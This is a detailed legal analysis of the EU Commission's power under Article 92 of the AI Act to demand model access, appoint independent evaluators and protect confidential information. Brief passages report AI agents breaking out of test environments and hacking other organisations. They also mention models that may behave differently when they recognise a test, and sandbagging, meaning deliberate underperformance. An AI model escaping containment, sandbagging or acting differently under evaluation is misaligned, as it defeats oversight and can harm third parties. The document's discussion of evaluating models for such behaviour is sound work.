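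Throughput can determine whether a test is practical. Suppose evaluators want to give a model 100 hacking tasks and run each one 20 times, with half an hour per attempt, for a total of 1,000 hours. The test takes more than eight days if the provider's system runs five attempts at a time, but ten hours if it runs 100.

The Commission sets the deadline case by case. If it notified a provider on Monday 1 March 2027 and allowed ten working days, the period would run from Tuesday 2 March to Monday 15 March. The provider could ask for an extension before then but would have to give reasons, and the Commission would consider whether the delay might harm its investigation.

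This deadline is for opening access, and neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation specifies how long evaluators may keep using the model. The Future of Life Institute asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk in its consultation response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission did not add such a rule, so it can insist on a longer test than private evaluators usually get or settle for a short one.

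### What the Commission can ask for

Under Article 2(2) of the Implementing Regulation, the access can include:

- **APIs**, through which evaluators can run large numbers of tests.
- **Internal access**, a term that the Regulation does not define. It presumably means the interfaces and tools that staff use but customers cannot.
- **Source code**, such as the programs that train the model or decide which requests to block.
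- **Model weights**, which evaluators can examine or train further.
- **Hosting infrastructure**, meaning the computers and software on which the model runs. Evaluators could use this access to check how well the provider protects the weights from theft.
- **Inspecting and modifying the system's state** during an interaction with the model. For example, evaluators might suppress the internal activity that appears when a model recognises a test, and see whether it then behaves worse.

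The Commission can request every level of access that employees have, and more. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". If the Commission only wanted to know whether ordinary users can get past a model's refusals, it would have trouble justifying a request for the weights.

The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A small inconvenience would not breach this rule, but an automated filter that suspends the evaluators' account after a series of dangerous requests would, and so, probably, would contract terms that forbid attempts to bypass safeguards.

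The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that could track or record its access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

The Commission can demand more than the Code promises to private evaluators:

| | Evaluators before release, under the Code | The Commission, under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary commitment by signatories | Binding on every provider |
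| Who decides how deep the access goes | The provider, which must make it adequate | The Commission, which must keep it appropriate to the evaluation |
| Inside the model | Logits, activations and gradients, as appropriate | Weights, source code, infrastructure and system state |
| Version with the fewest safeguards | Named in the Code | Not named |
| Length of the test | At least 20 business days, as an example | No benchmark |
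| Records of the test | The provider may not undermine the test by storing or analysing inputs and outputs without permission | The Commission can have logging switched off |

Uuk wanted the Regulation to state that the Commission can test a model both with and without its safeguards. The adopted text does not say this, but that probably matters little. If the company's employees use a helpful-only version, the Commission can ask for the same access. If no such version exists, the Regulation does not clearly oblige the company to build one, but evaluators with access to the weights could themselves try to remove the refusals.

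### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published a draft of the Implementing Regulation on 12 March 2026 and invited comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes much of the draft's wording on access, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarises the rest.

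| Topic | Draft of March 2026 | Adopted text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the purpose of the test | None in the article on access | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Employee-level access | Included | Included, and no longer the upper limit |
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to "disable" it |
| Standard of access | "Timely and effective" | Without undue delay, within the deadline, and without constraints that materially impede the test |
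| Data shared in real time | The Commission decides the method | The Commission still decides, but may first invite the provider's suggestions |

The industry's main gain is the new link to the purpose of the test. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, called the access in the draft "unlimited" in its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It wanted APIs to be the preferred method and access to a model to be a last resort. The Act only partly supports this. The Commission must try information requests first when it assesses compliance, but not when it investigates systemic risks. Article 92(3) also allows access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools", without ranking them.

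BSA asked the Commission to delete access to source code. The deletion would have achieved little, because Article 92(3) of the Act mentions source code and a lower-ranking regulation cannot remove a power that the Act grants.

BSA's case against access to weights was stronger, since the Act does not mention them. BSA argued that regulators otherwise expect developers to guard weights closely, and cited a RAND study that identified 38 ways to attack them. It warned that governments with weaker security might also demand access to weights. It also noted that the Code does not require signatories to give them to evaluators.

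Uuk took the opposite view, that some systemic risks cannot be found through an API alone. He cited METR's test of OpenAI's o3 model. METR described the test as "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance.

The Commission kept the weights on its list. Much of BSA's concern is about copies leaving the company, but the Regulation refers to "access" to weights, not to handing them over. Evaluators could examine the weights on the provider's servers, and the Commission can make that a condition in its decision. A provider would still prefer a rule requiring the Commission to choose the least risky method.

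Companies also objected to employee-level access. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, called it "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". A company that let hundreds of engineers examine its model's internals would face a broader request than one that let only five do so. The objection has less force under the adopted text, which does not limit the Commission to the access employees have, so a company cannot shield a model from evaluators by denying its own staff access.

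CCIA Europe argued that switching off logging would conflict with the duty in Article 55(1)(d) to keep models with systemic risk secure. BSA added that a provider without logs could not check whether evaluators had used their access only for the stated purpose. Uuk supported the draft, because a provider that watched the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. Without any logs, however, a company might not notice an intruder using an evaluator's stolen password. Both sides have a point, so a sensible compromise would be to record who connects and how much data leaves the system, but not what the evaluators ask or what the model answers. The adopted text leaves room for this, since the Commission can disable logging only as far as necessary.

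BSA also feared that the power to "modify" a system's state would let officials alter a live product. The final wording refers to modifying the state "during interaction with the model", which suggests a test session rather than the service customers use, but it does not expressly require a separate copy.

BSA's concern about hosting remains unresolved. A provider may run its model on another company's cloud or publish the weights for others to run. BSA wanted the duty to cover only infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, with a separate procedure for other hosts. The adopted text makes no such distinction. In practice, a provider can give access only to systems that it controls or has a contractual right to open.

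### The long wait for Mythos

The EU's attempts to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 show how little the Commission could do before it had these powers. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. In late May, Commission officials planned to ask for access in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to one of its new models, as LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

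The visit seemed to work. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. But Anthropic believed it needed clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access, according to Quartz (2026), and the US government had already blocked some of its attempts to widen the programme. On 12 June, Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, became unavailable on US national security grounds, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

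On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", in a statement quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The problem went beyond ENISA; at the end of July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office and its external evaluators had also struggled to get access to Mythos and some other advanced models.

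ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after Anthropic's first announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA had obtained OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received.

ENISA got access to the model through a voluntary arrangement, so the case is not a precedent for a compulsory request. The Commission's new powers had begun to apply five weeks earlier, however, and may have strengthened its position in the talks. The Next Web presents the access as an early example of the AI Act at work and attributes the Commission's power to evaluate models to Article 55 instead of Article 92.

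### What became of the blueprint?

In July, the European Commission promised a blueprint for structured access in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The blueprint would explain how providers can give European organisations, such as public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, access to models with advanced cyber abilities. It would set criteria for who qualifies, add security conditions, and plan for cases in which a provider or a foreign government withdraws access.

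The blueprint is mainly meant to help organisations defend themselves with these models. It will not create new duties for providers or extend Article 92. It could have shortened the wait for ENISA, but an AI Office team checking compliance would still need the provider's consent or a formal decision. The Commission planned to finish the blueprint by the end of 2026 and appears not to have published it by early December.

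The same plan promises support for a European centre for evaluating AI models in 2027, partly because most of the leading outside evaluators are based elsewhere.

### Has the Commission used the power?

There is no public sign that the Commission had adopted an access decision under Article 92 by early December 2026. It had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from both companies broke out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. A Commission spokesperson, quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This statement seems to rule out an access decision against either company over these incidents. The Commission does not have to announce such decisions, so it could have adopted one against another provider.

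The requests covered external evaluation, security and monitoring, according to remarks by Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). If the Commission finds the replies insufficient, it will have the grounds it needs to evaluate a model for compliance.

The size of the AI Office's staff limits how many models the Commission can evaluate itself. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. A unit of about 40 people could probably manage only a few deep evaluations at a time, even with outside experts. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a recommendation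 by the policy organisation Pour Demain to increase the supervisory staff for general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

### Can the Commission reach an unreleased model?

The Commission probably cannot use Article 92 on an entirely new model that a company has used only for research and development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before that point.

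The October information requests raised this question. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubted that it does, because both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

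Article 55(1)(b) supports that argument, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, as well as from their release and use. But the duty applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose definition excludes prototypes. The two provisions are consistent if the duty covers the development of models that are already on the market or later reach it. On that reading, the Commission could examine how a provider had developed a released model, but could not demand access to a separate prototype.

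The exemption is narrower than it looks. Because the Commission treats all versions from the same large pre-training run as one model, an unreleased upgrade may belong to a model that is already on the EU market. Some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market. A limited release may also fall under the Act. If Anthropic had supplied Mythos commercially to just one bank in Frankfurt, it would have been hard to argue that the model was not on the EU market.

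Suppose a company sells one model in the EU and is testing two successors. The company made the first by training the released model further and the second in a new pre-training run. The Commission could probably demand access to the first successor but not to the second, even if the second was far more capable. The Commission could evaluate the second once the company placed it on the market.

Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation allows urgent measures to prevent a model from "being made available on the market", but it requires a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and it does not give evaluators access. The quoted wording might suggest a wider reach, and CCIA Europe argued that the provision exceeded the Act.

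### Providers outside the EU

Article 92 applies to companies inside and outside the EU under Article 2(1)(a) of the Act (reproduced by Osborne Clarke, 2026). Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before they place a model on the EU market, unless the model is open-source and does not carry systemic risk. The Commission can therefore deal with a representative in the EU even if the provider's engineers and servers are all elsewhere.

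The Commission rarely needs to enter a provider's offices, because evaluators can use an API from Brussels, and the provider can open its code and internal tools through a secure connection. But Article 92 gives the Commission no power to enter premises, so if a provider refuses access, officials cannot go to its data centre and take the weights. They have to rely on fines and on restricting the model's availability on the EU market.

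Open-weight models are easier to test because evaluators can download the weights without anyone's permission. Evaluators need Article 92 only for what the company has not published, such as its training code or internal tools. But these models are also harder to control. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that a representative in the EU has no control over copies of the weights, and cites enforcement against the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

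Foreign law could be a more serious obstacle. If the US government prohibited an American company from giving foreigners access to a model, an Article 92 decision would not lift the prohibition. The company would have to seek an American licence, breach one of the two laws, or perhaps withdraw the model from the EU. Withdrawal might end the risk from the company's own sales in Europe, but would not protect Europeans from attacks launched with the model from outside the EU.

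## Whom can the Commission appoint to test a model?

The Commission can appoint outside experts who have the necessary skills and are independent of AI companies. Article 92(2) of the Act gives it this power, and Articles 3 and 4 of the Implementing Regulation set out how it must check independence and select experts. These rules are legally binding, unlike the Code's definition of independence for evaluators that providers hire.

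### The conditions an expert must meet

Experts appointed under Article 92(2) must meet the conditions that Article 68(2) sets for the scientific panel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* page, they must be able to demonstrate particular expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

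The word "any" makes the second condition very broad. It covers the company whose model the Commission wants to test, that company's rivals, and every business that sells an AI product. The Act does not define independence, but under Article 3(1) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, the Commission must take these factors into account:

- Shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources. The text does not say with whom, but it presumably means a provider. A professor who spends one day a week at an AI company would be an example, and so perhaps would a laboratory that relies on a company's free computing credits.
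- Earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission. The Regulation does not explain whether these count for or against an expert. They might show that the expert has passed the checks before, or that the expert has come to depend on the Commission's money.
- Contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

Each expert must also make a declaration of interests, following the standard in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the scientific panel. Experts must declare anything that people could reasonably see as compromising their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members, such as a spouse's job at OpenAI.

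Article 68(4) of the Act requires panel members' declarations of interests to be made public. Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation expressly extends this requirement to experts from outside the panel, so a provider may find it harder to learn about those experts' interests.

### A firm that worked for a rival

Suppose the Commission wants to start testing company A's model on 1 March 2027, and the best candidate is an evaluation firm that completed a paid test of a rival's model on 1 July 2026, eight months earlier. Because that contract falls within the 12 months, the Regulation requires the Commission to take it into account, but the contract does not automatically disqualify the firm.

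Automatic disqualification would also be unworkable. Anyone who opens an API account enters into a contract with the provider. If every contract from the past year ruled an expert out, the Commission could appoint only people who had not recently paid to use a commercial model, and few of them would be good testers. The panel's own rules avoid this by barring only contracts that could affect a member's independence.

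If the firm's contract with the rival brought in only 3% of its annual income and neither side plans further work, the Commission could reasonably appoint the firm. The case for appointing it would be much weaker if the rival supplied a third of its income and the two were negotiating another contract. The firm would then have a reason to please the rival, which might welcome a harsh report on company A. The firm could also lose its appointment if it signed the new contract during the evaluation, because experts must remain independent throughout.

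The 12 months are a minimum, so the Commission could also consider a large contract that ended 14 months ago.

Past work for company A itself could be a bigger problem. If the firm had tested the same model before release and found no serious danger, the Commission would be asking it to check its own conclusion. An evaluator that a signatory hires under the Code may therefore be a poor choice to test that model later for the Commission, even though few outsiders know the model better.

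### Objecting to an expert

A provider cannot veto the Commission's choice of experts, but it can submit reasoned observations if it thinks an appointed expert does not meet the conditions. The Regulation does not set a deadline for these observations or suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers them. It also does not expressly require the Commission to tell the provider who the experts are, although the provider would find it hard to object to them without knowing.

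The Commission may end an appointment if:

- a material change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence;
- the expert fails to maintain adequate protection for confidential information;
- the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the conditions.

The last ground is hard to prove. In the example, company A could easily prove that the firm had worked for its rival, but the contract alone would not prove a lack of independence. An email in which the rival promised the firm more work in return for a damaging report would be far stronger evidence. Even then, the Regulation provides only that the Commission "may" end the appointment.

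The last ground refers to observations under Article 3(4), but the right to submit them is in Article 3(5). A court would probably treat this as a drafting error.

A more serious gap concerns ties that an expert concealed. If the Commission itself discovered an old shareholding that the expert had never declared, none of the grounds would clearly apply, because the expert's circumstances would not have changed and the provider would have made no observations. The Commission would probably have to rely on its contract with the expert or argue that the discovery counts as a change.

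### Three ways to select experts

Article 4 of the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission find experts in three ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria, build a standing list from the responses, and appoint people from that list without another selection procedure. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also buy the work through the EU's ordinary public procurement procedures, for example with a call for tenders.

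A standing list or the panel would suit an urgent test after a serious incident, because the Commission would already have a pool of candidates. A tender takes months, but the Commission can use it to hire a whole team with its own software and equipment.

The Commission must still check the independence of an expert it appoints directly from the panel. Panel members may not work for a provider during their term if this could affect their independence, but the panel's rules have no specific provision on contracts that ended earlier. Someone who stopped advising an AI company in May 2026, just before the first term began, could therefore sit on the panel, but the Commission would still have to weigh the old contract before appointing them to test a model in February 2027.

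### The scientific panel

On 1 June, the Commission announced that it had appointed the panel's 60 members for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and AI's effects on society. The panel had held its first meeting by early August.

The European Commission's rules cap the panel at 60 members and reserve at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. On a full panel, that leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else, including Americans and Britons. Each of the 30 countries with reserved seats should have between one and three members, if enough qualified people apply. The rules therefore limit how many members the Commission can draw from the places where most of the leading evaluators work.

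Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so appointing a professor does not bring in the professor's laboratory. They also have other work for the panel, which can include helping national authorities. The selection criteria include expertise in fundamental rights and in particular industries, so not every member will know how to test a frontier model. The panel is therefore better suited to providing a few specialists, who could design a test or interpret its results, than a complete testing team.

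One conflict of interest is specific to panel members. A member who helped draft a warning that a model is dangerous may not test that model with an open mind. The panel's rules require the Commission to consider whether appointing a member to test a model would harm the member's current work for the panel and, if so, to give that work to someone else. They do not address bias from earlier panel work, so the Commission would have to deal with it under the general requirement of objectivity.

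### The contracts for technical assistance

The AI Office has already hired outside help through a tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued the tender at €9.08 million across six lots, and a contract notice of July 2025 estimated its value at €9.33 million. The values below come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post by someone who works in EU procurement.

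| Lot | Subject | Estimated value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | Consortium led by FAR.AI |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Not widely reported |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not widely reported |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Leader not widely reported; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Team led by Technopolis Group |
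| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Not widely reported |

The first five lots involve similar work. According to the Commission's tender notice, contractors hold workshops to identify how a model could cause harm and at what point the risk becomes serious. They then build new tests, which stay private to the Commission, and adapt public ones. They also write a standard procedure for assessing risk and brief the Office on new developments. On request, they run complex evaluations, including red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful.

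The first lot went to a consortium of specialists led by FAR.AI. Its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors, for three years. The fifth lot went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. That project runs until the end of 2028.

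Winning a lot in the tender does not by itself make a contractor an appointed expert under Article 92. The Commission signed these contracts before the Implementing Regulation existed, and much of the work, such as building tests, does not require compulsory access to a model. If the Commission wanted FAR.AI to test a particular company's model on its behalf, it could probably rely on the completed tender as its selection procedure. But it would still have to check FAR.AI's independence for that evaluation, and would be wise to check its partners and subcontractors too.

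### Skilled or independent?

The best evaluators often have ties to providers because people learn to test frontier models by doing it, and they need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. The developer may also pay them.

SecureBio, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the model's release in April 2026. If the Commission wanted SecureBio to evaluate an OpenAI model in January 2027, it would have to consider any contract behind that earlier test. It could choose another evaluator, but the field is small enough that the same organisations keep appearing. SecureBio (2026) says it had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's testing centre, and FAR.AI works on two of the Commission's six lots.

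The Commission could pay evaluators enough to give up work for providers, but the current contracts are too small for that. Lot 1 is worth about €600,000 a year over three years. Split equally among its six organisations, that would be €100,000 each a year, roughly the cost of one specialist. Another obstacle, according to the forum post on the tender, is that many organisations with AI safety expertise do not bid for EU contracts, while consultants who know the paperwork do.

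Mixed teams might be more realistic. An evaluator with extensive experience at several AI companies could design the tests, and an academic with no recent commercial ties could score the answers and write the conclusions. The Commission would still have to regard each expert as independent, but the result would not depend on one person's ties.

A flexible standard is probably right for such a small field, because a strict ban would exclude many of the people best able to find dangerous capabilities. But neither providers nor evaluators can predict how the Commission will treat a particular contract. An evaluator might turn down paid work for fear of losing a future appointment, or accept it and learn too late that it counted against them. The AI Office has proposed a system for scoring the independence of evaluators that providers hire, and it could publish a similar one for its own experts.

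### The Office's own staff

The Commission needs fewer outside experts if its own staff can run the tests. On 18 May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". According to The Next Web, the five were Brando Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss and Kristian Vigenin.

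The Commission does not appear to have published a reply to their letter. The closest it came was its answer to another member, Piotr Müller, who asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules on advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen gave the Office's staff numbers and said that most people in its safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She also pointed to support from ENISA. Her answer shows that the unit has relevant skills, but not that it has enough people for the number of models it must supervise.

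On 31 July, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That would increase its staff from just over 140 to about 180, unless the earlier figure already included them. According to the European Commission, the Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser on subjects including model testing.

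The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that about 40 more posts will open during 2027, subject to the budget. Only some are for technology specialists who would build and run evaluations, since the call also covers lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. Recruits must be EU citizens with a working knowledge of a second EU language. Their first contract lasts one year and can be extended up to a total of six years. Those terms may not attract many specialists who could work for an AI company instead. The Implementing Regulation sets no nationality or language requirement for appointed experts, so the Commission can still appoint people with skills that it cannot recruit.

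## Who must keep a provider's information secret?

People who test a model closely, or read a company's account of how it works, may learn things that the company's rivals would pay for. The law requires officials and the experts they appoint to keep this information secret. Evaluators hired by the company are bound to secrecy mainly by contract.

### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the AI Act is binding law. It has applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to Article 113(b) as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The *Article 78* page in an unofficial copy of the Act mistakenly gives the date as 2 August 2026.

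Paragraph 1 covers the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (organisations that certify some high-risk products) and anyone else "involved in the application" of the Act. They must respect the confidentiality of what they learn in their work, and protect in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
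- the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

The list does not mention model weights, but weights that a company keeps secret would almost certainly count as confidential business information. Some items on the list protect people other than the provider. If the Commission's private test questions leaked, for example, it could no longer rely on them in later investigations. During a test, a model might also produce instructions for making a pathogen. These may not be a trade secret, but releasing them would endanger the public.

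The protection of trade secrets has an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, Directive 2016/943. These include exercising freedom of expression and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. An expert who revealed that a company had hidden a serious danger might therefore have a defence. But the exception applies only to the protection of trade secrets, so the expert could still be in trouble for disrupting an investigation.

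Under paragraph 2, the authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk of AI systems and for using their powers. For example, if the Commission only wanted to know whether a training run had passed 10^25 operations, it could probably find out from computing records without the training code. The rule restricts individual requests but does not give companies a general right to keep trade secrets from the Commission.

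The authorities must also protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. That could take years, because the European Commission's Implementing Regulation gives the Commission five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts the period, up to ten years in total, or longer if the case goes to court. The Commission could reasonably keep a test report as evidence for that long, but keeping a copy of the weights would be harder to justify.

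Paragraph 3 covers information that authorities exchange in confidence, and it matters little to most model providers. It applies when police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use certain high-risk AI systems and disclosure would endanger public and national security. Anyone who wants to disclose the information must first consult the authority that supplied it and the one using the system. When such authorities develop these systems themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may see it. Companies that develop general-purpose models have no similar right to keep their documents on site.

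Under Article 78(4), these duties do not prevent authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. If the AI Office learned that a model could break into hospital networks, Article 78 would not stop it from alerting national authorities.

Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary. The Commission or member state must have a confidentiality arrangement with the other country that guarantees adequate protection, and must follow any relevant international and trade agreements. The paragraph does not require the provider's consent, so officials outside the EU may read what a company tells the Commission about its safeguards.

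### How a provider's documents come under Article 78

Two provisions apply Article 78 to the documents model providers must produce. Article 53(7) covers information obtained under Article 53, such as the technical documentation for any general-purpose model. Article 55(3) covers information obtained under Article 55, such as risk assessments and incident reports for models with systemic risk. Both expressly include trade secrets, according to the consolidated text reproduced by Eduverse.

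Neither provision mentions what the Commission learns from a formal information request under Article 91 or from its own tests under Article 92, but Article 78(1) already covers everything the Commission obtains in its work. Signatories also send the AI Office material that the Act does not specifically require. The recitals to the Code that Samwald and colleagues drafted confirm that the Office will treat this material under Article 78.

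Article 53(7) may also bind private companies. Providers must give technical information to businesses that build products on their models, so those businesses obtain it "pursuant to this Article". On a literal reading, they must keep it confidential even without a contract. A provider would still be wise to sign one, because Article 78 is mainly written for authorities.

Under Article 70(5), national authorities must also follow the confidentiality rules in Article 78. Members of the scientific panel must separately keep what they learn confidential under Article 68(4). The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but it must give good reasons, and the request must be necessary and proportionate to the panel's work.

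### Officials and appointed experts

Commission staff have an older and broader duty under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It forbids officials, other staff and committee members from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about businesses, their commercial relations and their costs. The duty continues after they leave their jobs.

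Appointed experts are usually not EU officials, so Article 3(3) of the Implementing Regulation expressly requires them to comply with Article 339. They also have several more specific duties under Article 3:

- They must commit to keeping sensitive information confidential, intact and available to the Commission.
- They must commit to maintaining appropriate security protocols throughout their appointment. Before appointing them, the Commission has to assess whether they have such protocols or can use someone else's. A professor working alone might qualify by using a university's secure systems.
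- The limits in Article 78(2) apply to them with the necessary changes, so they should collect only what they need, protect it and delete it afterwards.

These rules offer weaker protection against experts who later work for a rival. Suppose an expert spends two months studying company A's safeguards for the Commission and then joins company B. The expert must not tell B what A does, but could find it hard to forget which approaches worked. The Implementing Regulation sets no waiting period and does not require former experts to report a new job. It does require outside lawyers and experts who read the Commission's file on behalf of a company under investigation to tell the Commission promptly if they join that company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it.

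### Evaluators hired by the provider

It is unclear whether Article 78 also binds evaluators that a company hires. They help the company comply, so they could count as persons "involved in the application" of the Act. But the examples Article 78 names are authorities and certification bodies, and the European Commission's *Recital 167* page gives the purpose of confidentiality as "trustful and constructive cooperation of competent authorities". The narrower reading, which excludes hired evaluators, is more natural, and companies do not rely on the wider one.

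The Code relies on contracts instead. Signatories commit to requiring that evaluators have security protocols and agree to protect any confidential information they need, but this commitment is not a law that binds evaluators. An evaluator that only sends prompts to a model may not need confidential information, although a company will usually want the evaluator to keep quiet about an unreleased product.

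The Code contains no template for a confidentiality agreement. A typical agreement defines the protected information, limits what the evaluator may use it for and who may see it, and requires the evaluator to return or delete it. It also sets how long the duty of confidentiality lasts and which country's law applies. It usually excludes information that is already public or that the evaluator developed independently, and it allows disclosures that the law requires.

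Companies rarely publish these agreements in full, but evaluators sometimes describe them. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR said it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR added that its other published reports had not required such approval. The published terms of Anthropic's bug bounty are stricter, since they can require participants to keep a jailbreak secret even after it has been fixed.

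A company can reasonably have the right to check a report for trade secrets, but letting it approve the whole text could allow it to suppress criticism. A better clause would give the company a fixed period to identify specific secrets and leave the conclusions to the evaluator. This would also fit the Code's definition of independence.

An agreement could also keep information from the AI Office. Under Measure 7.4, a signatory includes available reports by outside evaluators in its Model Report only as far as "existing confidentiality" obligations allow. A company might sign an agreement that forbids sharing the evaluator's report, and then cite that agreement as the reason for leaving the report out.

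This would be a poor excuse if the agreement protected only the company's own secrets, because the company could consent to sharing them. Measure 7.3 would also require the company to give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The Commission could demand further information from the company under Article 91 of the Act, but it could not use that article to question the evaluator directly. The evaluator's staff may have some protection, since Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report infringements. The simplest solution is a clause that expressly allows the evaluator to speak to the Office.

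### Following one report

Suppose company A, a signatory, hires an evaluator to test a new model before release. Three pages of the evaluator's 60-page report describe an unusual feature of the architecture that makes the model cheap to run.

| What happens to the report | Who may read the three pages | Their duty of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator writes it | The evaluator's team and company A | The evaluator's contract with A |
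| A includes it in the Model Report | AI Office staff who work on the model | Article 78 and Article 339 |
| The Office consults the scientific panel | Panel members who need it for their task | Articles 68(4) and 78 |
| The Office shares it with a national authority | That authority's staff | Articles 70(5) and 78 |
| The Commission appoints an expert to test the model | The expert, if the pages are needed for the test | Article 3 of the Implementing Regulation and Article 339 |
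| The Commission uses it as evidence against company B | B's named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts | Terms of disclosure set by the Commission |

The second step may give the Office more information than A expected. The Code requires only a high-level description of the architecture in the Model Report. Signatories must also keep a detailed description, but they hand it over only if the Office asks. If A included the evaluator's full report, it would give the Office those details without being asked. A could ask the evaluator to put the three pages in a separate annex, and then seek the Office's agreement to leave the annex out.

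The evaluator's contract with A does not bind the Office or anyone the Office shares the report with. They have legal duties instead, which A cannot negotiate. A can still help protect the three pages by marking them as confidential and explaining why. If it marks all 60 pages, officials will find it harder to tell which details are sensitive.

### If the report becomes evidence

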